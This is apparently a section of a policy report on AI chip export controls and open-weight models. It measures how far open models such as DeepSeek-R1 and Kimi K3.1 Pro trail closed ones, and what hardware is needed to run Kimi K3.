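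American officials still measure chips in TPP, but they now sometimes consider memory bandwidth too. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allows case-by-case review of sales to China for chips below both 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Bandwidth matters for running models because it limits how quickly a chip can generate text. The amount of memory matters too, but neither the 2025 nor the 2026 rule's threshold covers it. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so a country that filled the 2025 cap with H200s could have held about three-quarters more model weights in memory than one that filled it with H100s.

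## From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro: how far open models trail

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted published weights from its January 2025 rule partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Within days, on January 20, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length in writing before it answers. *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (Ball, 2025) called it the first model to publicly match o1, then OpenAI's frontier reasoning model.

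DeepSeek's own comparison was slightly more modest. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares R1 with the version of o1 dated December 17, 2024. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition for high-school students, against 79.2 for o1, and the two were also nearly level at repairing real software. R1 was behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5 per cent to 75.7) and far behind on short factual questions (30.1 to 47.0). DeepSeek's researchers took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because they had difficulty accessing o1 from mainland China.

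### How many chips R1 took

DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, whose weights it had published in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's training at 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with the American export rules of 2022. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, mostly on 512 H800s, which adds $294,000.

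A cluster of 2,048 chips is only about 4 per cent of the 50,000 H100s that the American rule would have allowed a middle-tier country, and it would barely have qualified for Epoch AI's list of AI supercomputers in March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, yet V3 scores higher on Epoch's index of general capability.

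The cluster was only part of DeepSeek's resources. The V3 report says the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments. IGCC, a University of California research institute, cites outside estimates nearer $100 million that include engineering and other accumulated costs. Heim and Huang write in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that DeepSeek had operated Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s, reportedly held 50,000 H800s, and could rent more chips from cloud companies. They think the company probably needed that hardware for the trial and error that produced its efficient methods.

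The figure for the final training run is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling formulas to V3's size and training data and estimates about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3's low training cost is therefore consistent with the known relationship between compute and model size.

### The argument over export controls

American technology shares fell sharply on January 27, and many commentators concluded that the export controls on China had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress, because engineers who cannot get more chips have to find ways to use fewer, while American engineers can buy more. The article also pointed to a black market in chips and the ease of renting them abroad.

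Lennart Heim, a co-author of both the Sastry and the Pilz papers, was among those who disagreed. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), he and Ashley Lin argued that a cheaper model was to be expected, because better algorithms had been halving the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months for 12 years. They added that if scarcity produced better research, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. They also noted that DeepSeek had bought its A100s before the controls began and had trained V3 on H800s, which match the H100's performance and which the US did not ban until October 2023. The H100 has 6.7 times the computing performance of the H20, which China could still buy.

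Heim and Huang quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute for the same results, because they were half as efficient in training and half as efficient in using data. He also said that the company's problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips". The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) found that DeepSeek had used its hardware well but still needed highly sophisticated chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that cheaper AI could increase use so much that the world would still need vast amounts of computing power.

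The reply is convincing but limited. DeepSeek trained R1 on chips that the controls did not yet cover, so R1 could not show that strict controls fail, but it also could not show that they work. Brookings' claim that scarcity caused the innovation is hard to test because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips.

The dispute over how many chips DeepSeek owned matters little to a country with no AI developers. Once R1's weights were public, a ministry in Ghana could run the model whether DeepSeek had 2,000 accelerators or 50,000. Heim and Huang accept much of this. They write that models may be less of a strategic moat than many assume, and that limits on chips matter most for uses that need large-scale deployment and least for a single user. The ministry needs to know how far the best model it can download trails the best one that others can buy.

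### Dating a score

An open model's lag is the number of days between the release of its weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Measuring it requires a score that covers both kinds of model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it was released on January 20, 2025. OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early version of o1, 130 days earlier, on September 12, 2024.

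Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models when Meta published it in July 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Moonshot then published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, came out on December 1, scored 323 and was 175 days behind. The best closed model on December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

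Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days at release to 93 by December 3. A lag grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so the figure at release is the best case. A ministry that installed Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out and used it until K3.1 Pro appeared 100 days later would have started 95 days behind and ended 195 days behind, with an average of 145. Switching to K3.1 Pro that day would have cut its lag to 64 days.

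In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and at times there was no gap. A later Epoch AI analysis compared the best open model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026 with the history of the closed frontier. The average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

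Open models trail closed ones by longer on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public. One way to measure the lag is to count the time from when a closed model first passes a given score, such as 50 per cent, to when an open model does. By this measure, open models in 2026 were four to six months behind across nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind across eight private ones. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

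| Measurement | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average | January 2023 to October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| The same, under a stricter rule | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | At release, November 4, 2026 | 64 days |
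| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | At release, December 1, 2026 | 175 days |

All these figures describe the largest open models, which need many chips. Models that fit on one gaming graphics card are further behind. The lag in a single field, such as hacking, can also differ from the lag in a general score.

### Why the figures differ

Tuning probably explains part of the difference between public and private benchmarks. A developer can train a model on questions like those in a public test, or fail to remove the test itself from the training data. DeepSeek's researchers tried to prevent the second problem by deleting any training text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question. They deleted about six million texts in mathematics alone. They acknowledge that this filter misses paraphrases, so R1's scores on older benchmarks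 may be too high. Epoch AI considers it plausible that open developers tune for public benchmarks more aggressively than closed ones do.

If so, the lag on private benchmarks is a better guide to what a ministry would notice, because developers haven't tuned their models for the ministry's own work. But the private figures are biased towards a longer lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Closed developers have also had some exposure to a few of the supposedly private tests. So the true lag on unfamiliar work is probably longer than four months, though eight to ten months may overstate it.

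Open developers can also learn from closed models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek demonstrated this with its own model, R1, by further training six smaller models built by Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. This gave them some of R1's reasoning ability at a fraction of the cost. A developer can do something similar with answers bought from a closed model, but only after that model has gone on sale. This would shorten the lag most in the areas the bought answers cover, which may well be the areas that popular benchmarks test.

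The measured lag also depends on the index. On Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, but on Epoch's index it was level with the best closed model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 was 130 days behind on Raschka's measure, but an analyst who looked only at the mathematics competition could say it had matched a version of o1 that was 34 days old.

Epoch's figures also depend on how it decides whether an open model has caught up with a closed one. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). If the two-point gap with Gemini 3 Pro is real, closed models had passed K2.6's level at least five months before it came out. If the gap is noise, K2.6 had caught up with Gemini 3 Pro and the lag was shorter. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up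 if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of simulated resamplings of the data. When Epoch requires the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rises from four months to six.

### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months does not show how much better the closed models are. If F(t) is the best closed model's score at time t and the lag is L, the gap in capability is F(t) − F(t − L), which is how much the closed frontier gained in the last L months. If the frontier gains one point a month, open models that trail by four months are four points behind. If progress speeds up to two points a month and the lag stays the same, the gap doubles to eight points.

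Scores on the Progress Index may already be rising faster. Closed models took 84 days to gain 14 points, from Amazon Ergo's score of 323 to Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337, and gained another 31 in the next 93 days. Scores jump when new models are released, so two intervals are weak evidence that progress has accelerated. In December 2026, a three-month lag left users of open models 31 points behind. A lag of similar length in early September would have left them fewer points behind if closed models were improving more slowly then.

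On Epoch AI's index, open models also look further behind in points than in months. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5, so a gap as large as the one between them represents about eight months of progress at the frontier, twice the reported lag. The figures differ because Epoch accounts for statistical uncertainty when it measures the lag but not when it measures the gap. The gap's apparent growth from 7 points to 8 may not be real, because Epoch refits the index as new scores arrive. Between the two analyses, the score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 144 to 147, while GPT-5 stayed at about 150.

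Even if open models stay the same number of months behind, the gap in the length of tasks they can complete grows as models improve. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In METR's data, this length has doubled about every seven months, so a model four months behind can handle tasks about two-thirds as long as the leader can. The shortfall is about 20 minutes when the leader can handle one-hour tasks, and more than five hours when the leader can handle 16-hour tasks.

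### Models that developers keep back

Every lag in the table starts from the day a closed model went on sale, which may be long after its developer finished it. Heim and Huang warned in January 2025 that American companies were keeping their best capabilities private. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company held back its Mythos model for four months. If Anthropic had held back Claude Fable 5.1 for four months too, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been about six months behind what Anthropic had in-house, rather than two.

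The gap between the best released models and the best internal ones may be widening. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models are safe to release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that AI's risks depend partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company has also delayed training its next model.

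A delay in training slows the progress of Anthropic's best internal models, while a pause in releases only delays public access to them. If closed developers stop releasing new models, open models will appear to catch up, even if the companies' internal models are improving faster than before. A shorter lag in 2027 would therefore be ambiguous unless analysts knew what the companies were withholding.

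Developers can also use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Amodei has proposed a law that would make them wait before doing so, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes also requiring that the public have had access to the model for at least 90 days before developers use it this way. Patel's concern is safety, but the requirement would also keep the best released models closer to the best internal ones and let open developers start learning from each model sooner.

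An analyst comparing Brazil with Kenya can ignore private models, because neither country has access to them. But private models matter a great deal in a comparison with the United States, where the companies that hold them are based. For that comparison, a chip count is more useful than any published estimate of how far open models trail, because these companies also own much of the world's AI compute.

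### Will the gap close?

Researchers disagree about whether open models will catch up permanently. Pilz and colleagues expect the leading developers to stay ahead because efficiency gains help them as well as their followers. Their basic model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, but the leaders have raised theirs, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. The leaders have also stopped publishing their best algorithms, and both changes should widen the gap.

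The measured lags fit the prediction that a gap will persist, but they are surprisingly short. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, after training it with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations. GPT-5 had come out 173 days earlier and had taken about 11 times as many, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. The two models score 148 and 150 on Epoch's index, well within the margin of error. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every eight months, the rate Lin and Heim cite, it would take about 28 months to make up for an 11-fold shortage, but Moonshot reached a similar score in less than six. It may have found unusually good methods, learned from closed models, or tuned for the benchmarks, and Epoch AI may have overestimated GPT-5's compute. In any case, the developer's compute was a poor guide to how soon everyone else could download a model of similar quality.

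Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink even if they go on outspending everyone else. They compare a leading developer, whose spending grows every year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. They measure performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. As compute increases, loss falls towards a floor, and each further reduction takes more compute than the last. After t years, the difference in loss between the two developers is:

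ΔL = A[(g_a g_h)^t C_0]^(−α) − A[(g_a g_h g_i)^t C_0]^(−α)

Here C_0 is the compute both developers start with, and A and α describe how loss falls as compute grows. Both developers benefit from better hardware, which multiplies the computation a dollar buys by g_h = 1.4 each year, and from better algorithms, which multiply the value of that computation by g_a = 2.8 each year. Only the leader benefits from growth in its spending, which rises by a factor of g_i = 3.57 each year.

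With the paper's values for the other parameters (A = 1,070, α = 0.155 and C_0 = 10^20 operations), the gap rises from zero to a peak of about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after 20. By the tenth year the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as its rival, but its advantage is less than half its peak.

This result depends on the strong assumptions that both developers learn from the same kind of data and get every new algorithm at once, and that the only goal is to predict text. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that the model holds when AI systems learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, as R1 partly did. They also make an exception for contests, where a tiny difference in loss might decide who wins. The timing is uncertain too, since using an older estimate of α moves the peak from about three years to about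 ten.

The lags in months cannot show whether this theory is right because, under the theory, the lag keeps growing even as the difference in loss becomes small. In the equation, the meek developer at year t performs as well as the leader did at about year 0.52t, so after ten years it is nearly five years behind. The short lags in the table do suggest that Moonshot and DeepSeek are not "meek" in the paper's sense, because a developer on a fixed budget would fall further behind every year.

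A country that downloads models is closer to another case in the paper, a user with a fixed budget for running them. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year, the slowest of the estimates they consider. This user catches up much faster than a developer with a fixed training budget, because a tenfold drop in running costs lets the user run a model ten times larger, which takes about 100 times as much compute to train. The user keeps gaining on the leaders until it can afford to run the best model in existence. Without access to closed weights, it stops sooner, at the best open-weight model.

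The paper has little evidence from real models. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best has moved closer to the overall leader on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Among models of a fixed size, the gap between the best and the overall leader seems to have stayed the same or grown.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, July 2026), by the same three researchers and two colleagues, shows that the answer depends on what one measures. The paper writes performance as a function P(C) of compute. It calls a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers who start with the same compute C_0 shrinks to zero over time even when one's compute grows faster, so that P(b^t C_0) − P(a^t C_0) tends to zero for any growth rates b > a > 1. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up close to the limit. A measure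 that has no limit and grows fairly regularly is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), which rises by only 2 per cent when compute rises from 10^24 operations to 10^26. On all other measures, which the paper calls "mighty", the leader keeps an advantage for as long as its compute grows faster.

The gap between two models can look small on one measure and large on another. Suppose a model gets each step of a task wrong with probability ε. The longest task it will finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. That is 69 steps for a model that errs on 1 per cent of them, and about 690 for one that errs on 0.1 per cent. On a benchmark of single steps, the two models score 99 and 99.9 per cent and look almost equal, even though one can do tasks ten times as long. Similarly, an open model could match a closed one on short questions and still be far worse at a week of unsupervised programming.

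None of the measurements so far shows the gap closing. Open models trailed by 7 points on Epoch's index in one analysis and by 8 in the next, and the lag on private benchmarks has grown since R1. This is roughly what Fogelson and colleagues would predict for a combined index, because they note that such an index tends to rise with the logarithm of compute and has no upper limit. But they also expect the gap on a meek measure to widen for some time before it narrows, so less than four years of data cannot rule out convergence.

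Whether a capability has an upper limit affects how much governments can achieve by restricting chips. Fogelson and colleagues argue that if there is a limit, export controls delay a rival but cannot hold it back permanently. If there is none, controls can keep the gap open. For some dangerous uses, such as automating a phishing campaign, most of the harm may become possible as soon as a model is good enough, and an open model several months old may already be good enough. But the number of targets an attacker can reach has no such limit, and it depends partly on how many copies of the model the attacker's hardware can run.

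## From one gaming card to a 64-chip cluster: what it takes to run an open model

Running one copy of an open model can take anything from a single gaming card to several servers full of data-centre chips. The minimum hardware depends on memory, because the machine has to hold all the model's weights. Above that minimum, how much text the machine can process in a day depends on how fast its chips calculate, fetch weights from memory, and exchange results with each other.

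### A model on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI calculated how large a model fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory that cost less than $2,500. A weight stored at four bits takes up about 0.54 bytes with overheads, so 40 billion weights fill 21.6 gigabytes. The model also needs a cache of intermediate results for the text it is processing, so that it doesn't recompute them for each new token. Epoch allowed about 7 gigabytes for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 gigabytes for other software. The total is just under 31 gigabytes, so 40 billion weights is about the most the card can hold. Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 30 and 32 billion weights both fit.

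The researchers then collected test scores for the best open models that fit on a top gaming card, and for the best models of any size. They fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time and measured how many months apart the two lines were. The small models trailed by 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, and 6.3 on a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the gap was 12.4 months.

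In July 2025, Alibaba released a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights that scored 53 on the combined index. Less than eight months earlier, OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 and was one of the best models in the world. But GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a week after the Qwen model, scored 69.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than the scores suggest. The LM Arena results fit that warning, since it has no fixed set of questions to tune for and shows the longest lag. But the small models were catching up there, gaining 125 points a year while the leaders gained 80.

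The calculation also assumes short texts. Reasoning models could average 20,000 tokens per answer in 2025, and Epoch estimates that the cache for that many tokens takes about 16 gigabytes. That would leave room on the card for only about 25 billion weights, too few for either Qwen3 model unless the user compresses the cache or moves some data to slower memory.

Epoch's data end in August 2025, but Epoch later found that the best open models of any size were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks in 2026. A model that fits on a gaming card is unlikely to beat the best open model of any size, so it was probably at least that far behind on unfamiliar work. The lower end of the 6-to-12-month range therefore looks too optimistic for 2026, except on public tests.

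A police station or a small political party can buy a gaming card in a shop and run a model that would have been near the frontier a year or so earlier, without adding to its country's chip count.

### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 70 times as many as the gaming card can hold. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), calls it the first open model of its size. The model is a mixture-of-experts model with 896 experts, or separate blocks of weights, and each token passes through only 16 of them. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, which summarises the model's documentation, each token uses 104 billion weights in total.

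At exactly four bits each, 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, but the files Moonshot published take up 1.56 terabytes. According to a breakdown by the chipmaker AMD (2026), the experts fill 1,446 gigabytes, slightly more than four bits per weight, because every group of 32 weights also needs a shared scaling factor. The rest of the model has only about 2 per cent of the weights but fills 114 gigabytes, or 7 per cent of the space, because most of it is stored at 16 bits per weight.

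The difference between 1.4 and 1.56 terabytes determines which servers can run the model. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from Spheron, a company that rents out chips, says a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has 1,536 gigabytes of memory. That is enough for 1.4 terabytes but about 25 gigabytes short of the actual 1.56. A server with eight of the newer B300s has more than enough.

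| Cluster | Total memory (GB) | Left after the weights (GB) | Rent per hour, July 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s (192 GB each) | 1,536 | −25 | does not fit |
| 8 B300s (288 GB each) | 2,304 | 743 | about $46 |
| 16 H200s (141 GB each) | 2,256 | 695 | about $53 |
| 16 B200s (192 GB each) | 3,072 | 1,511 | about $85 |
| 32 H100s (80 GB each) | 2,560 | 999 | about $93 |

The rental prices are Spheron's lowest, for machines the owner can take back at any time. The H200 figure is half Spheron's price for 32 chips.

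Twenty H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, should be enough to hold the model's 1,561 gigabytes, but it took 32. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), in which another rental company describes its own test, explains why. The software splits each layer of the model evenly between the chips, so the number of chips has to divide both the model's 96 attention heads (parallel parts of a layer) and its layer width of 7,168. The largest number that divides both is 32. The next largest is 16, but each chip would then need to hold more than 90 gigabytes.

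There is also less spare memory than the table suggests. On Hyperstack's cluster, the weights took up nearly 60 gigabytes of each chip, not 49, because every chip needs its own copy of some parts of the model. That left 3.6 gigabytes per chip for the main cache, enough for about 140,000 tokens shared between all users, and the server could handle at most 49 requests at once. This cache could not hold a million tokens, although Hyperstack presents the model's full million-token window as intact.

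Newer chips with more memory avoid this problem. AMD calculated that the weights and a million tokens of text would fill only 71 per cent of the memory on eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 gigabytes each. K3's design helps because only 24 of its 93 layers store data for every token, while the other 69 keep a summary of fixed size.

Analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents by their speed, which ignores differences in memory. By that measure, 16 H200s equal 16 H100s, but only the H200s can run K3. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes K3 running on that hardware. An analyst who knows only that a country has 16 H100-equivalents cannot tell whether it can run K3, the largest open model of mid-2026.

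The minimum hardware also rises with each generation of models. Earlier Kimi models had about one trillion weights, or roughly half a terabyte at four bits, so a single server with eight H200s could hold one. A ministry that owned such a server would have had to double its hardware to run K3. Until it did, its country would have been unable to run the best open model, even though the country's chip count had not changed.

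### What a minimum cluster costs

At Spheron's rate, eight B300s cost about $400,000 a year to rent. Hyperstack paid $64 an hour for its 32 H100s, or about $560,000 a year, which is less than the table suggests. Both sums are tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading model. But these prices are unstable, and Spheron saw the cheapest H100 rate double in a single afternoon.

At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight H100s, the estimate from Sastry and colleagues cited earlier, a cluster of 32 draws about 41 kilowatts before cooling. That is roughly as much as 30 average American homes, and about one six-hundredth of the draw of a training cluster of 20,000 H100s. Inspectors looking for unusual electricity demand might find the training cluster, but they would almost certainly overlook the smaller one.

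Dell's catalogue entry for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists one of the company's standard servers, fitted with B300s, as compatible. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model with a popular open-source program, also includes a set-up with 32 of Huawei's Ascend A3 cards, which SGLang's developers have not finished verifying. If that set-up works well, a government that cannot buy American chips could still run the model, provided Huawei has cards to sell.

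Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, eight times the smallest number that works. It says K3 runs more efficiently when many chips share very fast connections. Spheron adds that the extra chips provide memory for long texts, capacity for more users, and some protection against breakdowns. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the instructions for another open-source program, gives eight chips as the minimum and recommends several servers for "real production traffic". A government could therefore run the model on eight chips and still be unable to offer it to the public.

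### How much text could 32 chips process?

A rough upper limit follows from the number of weights each token uses. Every active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs about 2 × 104 billion = 208 billion operations. If 32 H100s average 20 per cent of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second each, the number of tokens they can process each second is:

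(32 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.2) / (208 × 10^9) ≈ 30,000

That is 2.6 billion tokens a day, or about two billion words. In the earlier example, ten million people write 13 billion tokens a day, and reading all of it would take at least five such clusters.

Assuming 20 per cent is reasonable for reading. SGLang reports that 16 Nvidia GB200s (B200s that Nvidia sells with its own processors) each read 4,550 tokens a second. At 208 billion operations per token, each chip performed about 950 trillion useful operations a second. That is close to the full theoretical speed of an H100, though GB200s are considerably faster.

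vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that eight GB300s, the equivalent version of the B300, wrote 111 tokens a second for a single user. At that speed, each chip performed about 3 trillion useful operations a second, less than 1/300 of the rate SGLang measured for reading.

### Why writing is slower than reading

When a model reads a document, all the words are already there, so the chips can fetch a block of weights from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens. When the model writes, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chips must fetch the active weights again for every token and do only a little arithmetic with them.

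AMD's figures give a rough idea of the limit this sets. To generate one token, K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts (about 26 gigabytes) and nearly all of the 114 gigabytes of weights outside the experts. The chips therefore have to read about 140 gigabytes from memory for each token. Each MI355X can read at most 8 terabytes a second, so eight of them could generate no more than about 460 tokens a second for one user, however fast they calculate.

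Real systems are slower still because each token has to pass through 93 layers in turn, and at many points the chips must stop to combine their results. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes this waiting, along with the delay in starting hundreds of small calculations, as the main obstacle to generating text quickly for one user. LMSYS raised K3's speed from 44 tokens a second to 113, mostly by merging calculations and speeding up the exchanges between chips.

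They then used a shortcut to reach about 423. A small model predicts the next several tokens, and K3 checks them all in one pass, much as it would when reading text. K3 keeps the predictions that come before the first one it rejects. According to vLLM, which uses the same method, K3 advances by about 4.7 tokens per pass when writing code but only 2.6 in creative writing, which is harder to predict.

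Another remedy is to serve many users at once, so that the chips use each weight they fetch for several people's tokens. Each user waits a little longer, but the chips produce more tokens per second in total. Every user's cache must fit in memory, so the small amount left on Hyperstack's H100s limits how many users they can serve at once.

### Calculated and published speeds

The published measurements cover very different kinds of work:

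| Hardware | Work | Tokens per second | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s (calculated) | Any, at 20% of peak speed | 30,000 | 2.6 billion |
| 32 H100s | Writing for four users | 14 | 1.2 million |
| 8 GB300s | Writing for one user | 111 | 9.6 million |
| 8 GB300s | Writing for 48 coding agents | 541 | 47 million |
| 16 GB200s | Reading | 73,000 | 6.3 billion |
| 32 chips in LMSYS's fastest set-up | Reading and writing | 84,000 | 7.3 billion |

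The slowest result comes from a test that Spheron cites. With only four users, the cluster was far from fully loaded, so it could produce more than the 14 tokens a second measured. But a single user got just 5.8, slower than many people read. One likely cause is that H100s have to convert K3's four-bit weights before calculating with them. Another is slow connections, since the servers in Hyperstack's own test exchanged data over ordinary Ethernet and all 32 chips had to take part in every layer.

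LMSYS reached its highest figure by using half of the chips for reading and the other half for writing. That figure counts both the tokens read and the tokens written, so it is a poor guide to how quickly the system could write long answers. The 541 tokens a second for coding agents is a better guide, although these agents were working with very long texts, which slows the system down. Umans AI's *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes a small company's experience with a single server of eight B300s. The server could take 16 new requests of 8,000 tokens each at once and still write at 32 tokens a second or more. If that speed applies to each request, the total is at least 500 tokens a second, close to LMSYS's 541.

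The two measured 32-chip clusters in the table differ by a factor of 6,000. Better chips explain only a small part of that difference, and most of it must come from the connections, software, number of users, and mix of reading and writing, none of which an analyst can see in a chip count.

Better software can increase a country's capacity without new chips. In LMSYS's test with coding agents, eight GB300s at first performed poorly with 16 sessions because every chip stored the same cached text. Dividing the cache among the chips raised its capacity from 1.5 million to 12.2 million tokens and allowed the same hardware to handle 48 sessions. The software is open source, so a ministry that runs K3 can get improvements like this for free.

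### Long reasoning and teams of agents

K3 reasons in writing before every answer, and users can shorten this reasoning but not turn it off. The vLLM project warns people testing the model that it "thinks a lot before it answers" and that a low score often means they stopped it too early.

At 541 tokens a second, a server could generate about 93,000 answers a day if each took 500 tokens, but only about 2,300 if each took 20,000. Epoch AI found that the average output length of reasoning models was growing fivefold a year, compared with 2.2-fold for other models. If a country's users asked the same number of questions each year while answers grew fivefold, the capacity needed to generate them would also grow fivefold a year, unless more efficient inference made up the difference.

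Agents add to the demand for computing power because they work for hours and can divide a job among many copies. Moonshot AI describes one project in which K3 used more than 20 subagents at once to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events, and another in which it spent 48 hours designing a small chip without human help. If K3 had written continuously at 111 tokens a second for those 48 hours, it would have produced about 19 million tokens, equivalent to 38,000 short answers. The actual total was probably much lower, since agents spend some of their time waiting for other programs to finish.

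On the LMSYS server, two teams of 20 agents would take up most of the 48 sessions, and each agent would write only about 11 tokens a second. Two people, each running one team, might therefore use most of the capacity of a machine that could otherwise answer short questions for a whole ministry.

Agents read far more than they write because they go back over their earlier work at every step. Caching makes most of this reading cheap. Moonshot says that in coding work, more than 90 per cent of the input to its own service is already cached. It charges $0.30 per million tokens for cached input, compared with $3 for new input and $15 for output. But the cache takes up memory, so a small cluster that runs short of memory has to process the same text again.

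### Renting chips abroad

A government or private group can run an open model without having any chips in its own country. Hyperstack's 32 H100s were in Canada. Copying the weights to all four servers took about half an hour, and the model was ready to use 11 minutes after the engineers started the software. Spheron tells its customers to allow about 50 minutes for the whole process. Someone in a country with no accelerators could follow the same steps, and the chips would still be included in Canada's total in any count by territory.

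The renter can still lose access to the machines even without a government order, because the cheapest contracts let the owner take a machine back with little warning. Each chip holds a different part of the model, so losing one server stops the whole cluster. Customers can pay more for more reliable access, but when Spheron wrote its guide, B200s were the only chips suitable for K3 that it could offer on those terms.

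Someone who rents chips to run an open model can at least move to another provider and load the same weights there, which a customer of a closed model cannot do. A government could also keep a copy of the weights at home as insurance. The files fit on a few ordinary hard drives, but they would be useless in an emergency without machines to run them.

Running K3 independently is expensive for light use. A ministry whose staff need ten million output tokens a day would pay Moonshot $150 a day, plus a charge for input. Renting eight B300s costs about $1,100 a day, whether or not anyone uses them. A ministry that rented the chips would be paying mainly for privacy and for protection against Moonshot or the Chinese government cutting off the service.

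### Running slowly on ordinary memory

Users who can tolerate slower responses can also run a model on far fewer accelerators. Ordinary computer memory is much cheaper than the memory on an AI chip, and it works fairly well for a mixture-of-experts model because most of the model's weights are idle at any moment. The computer can keep most of the experts in ordinary memory and run them on its main processors, while a few graphics cards do the rest of the work.

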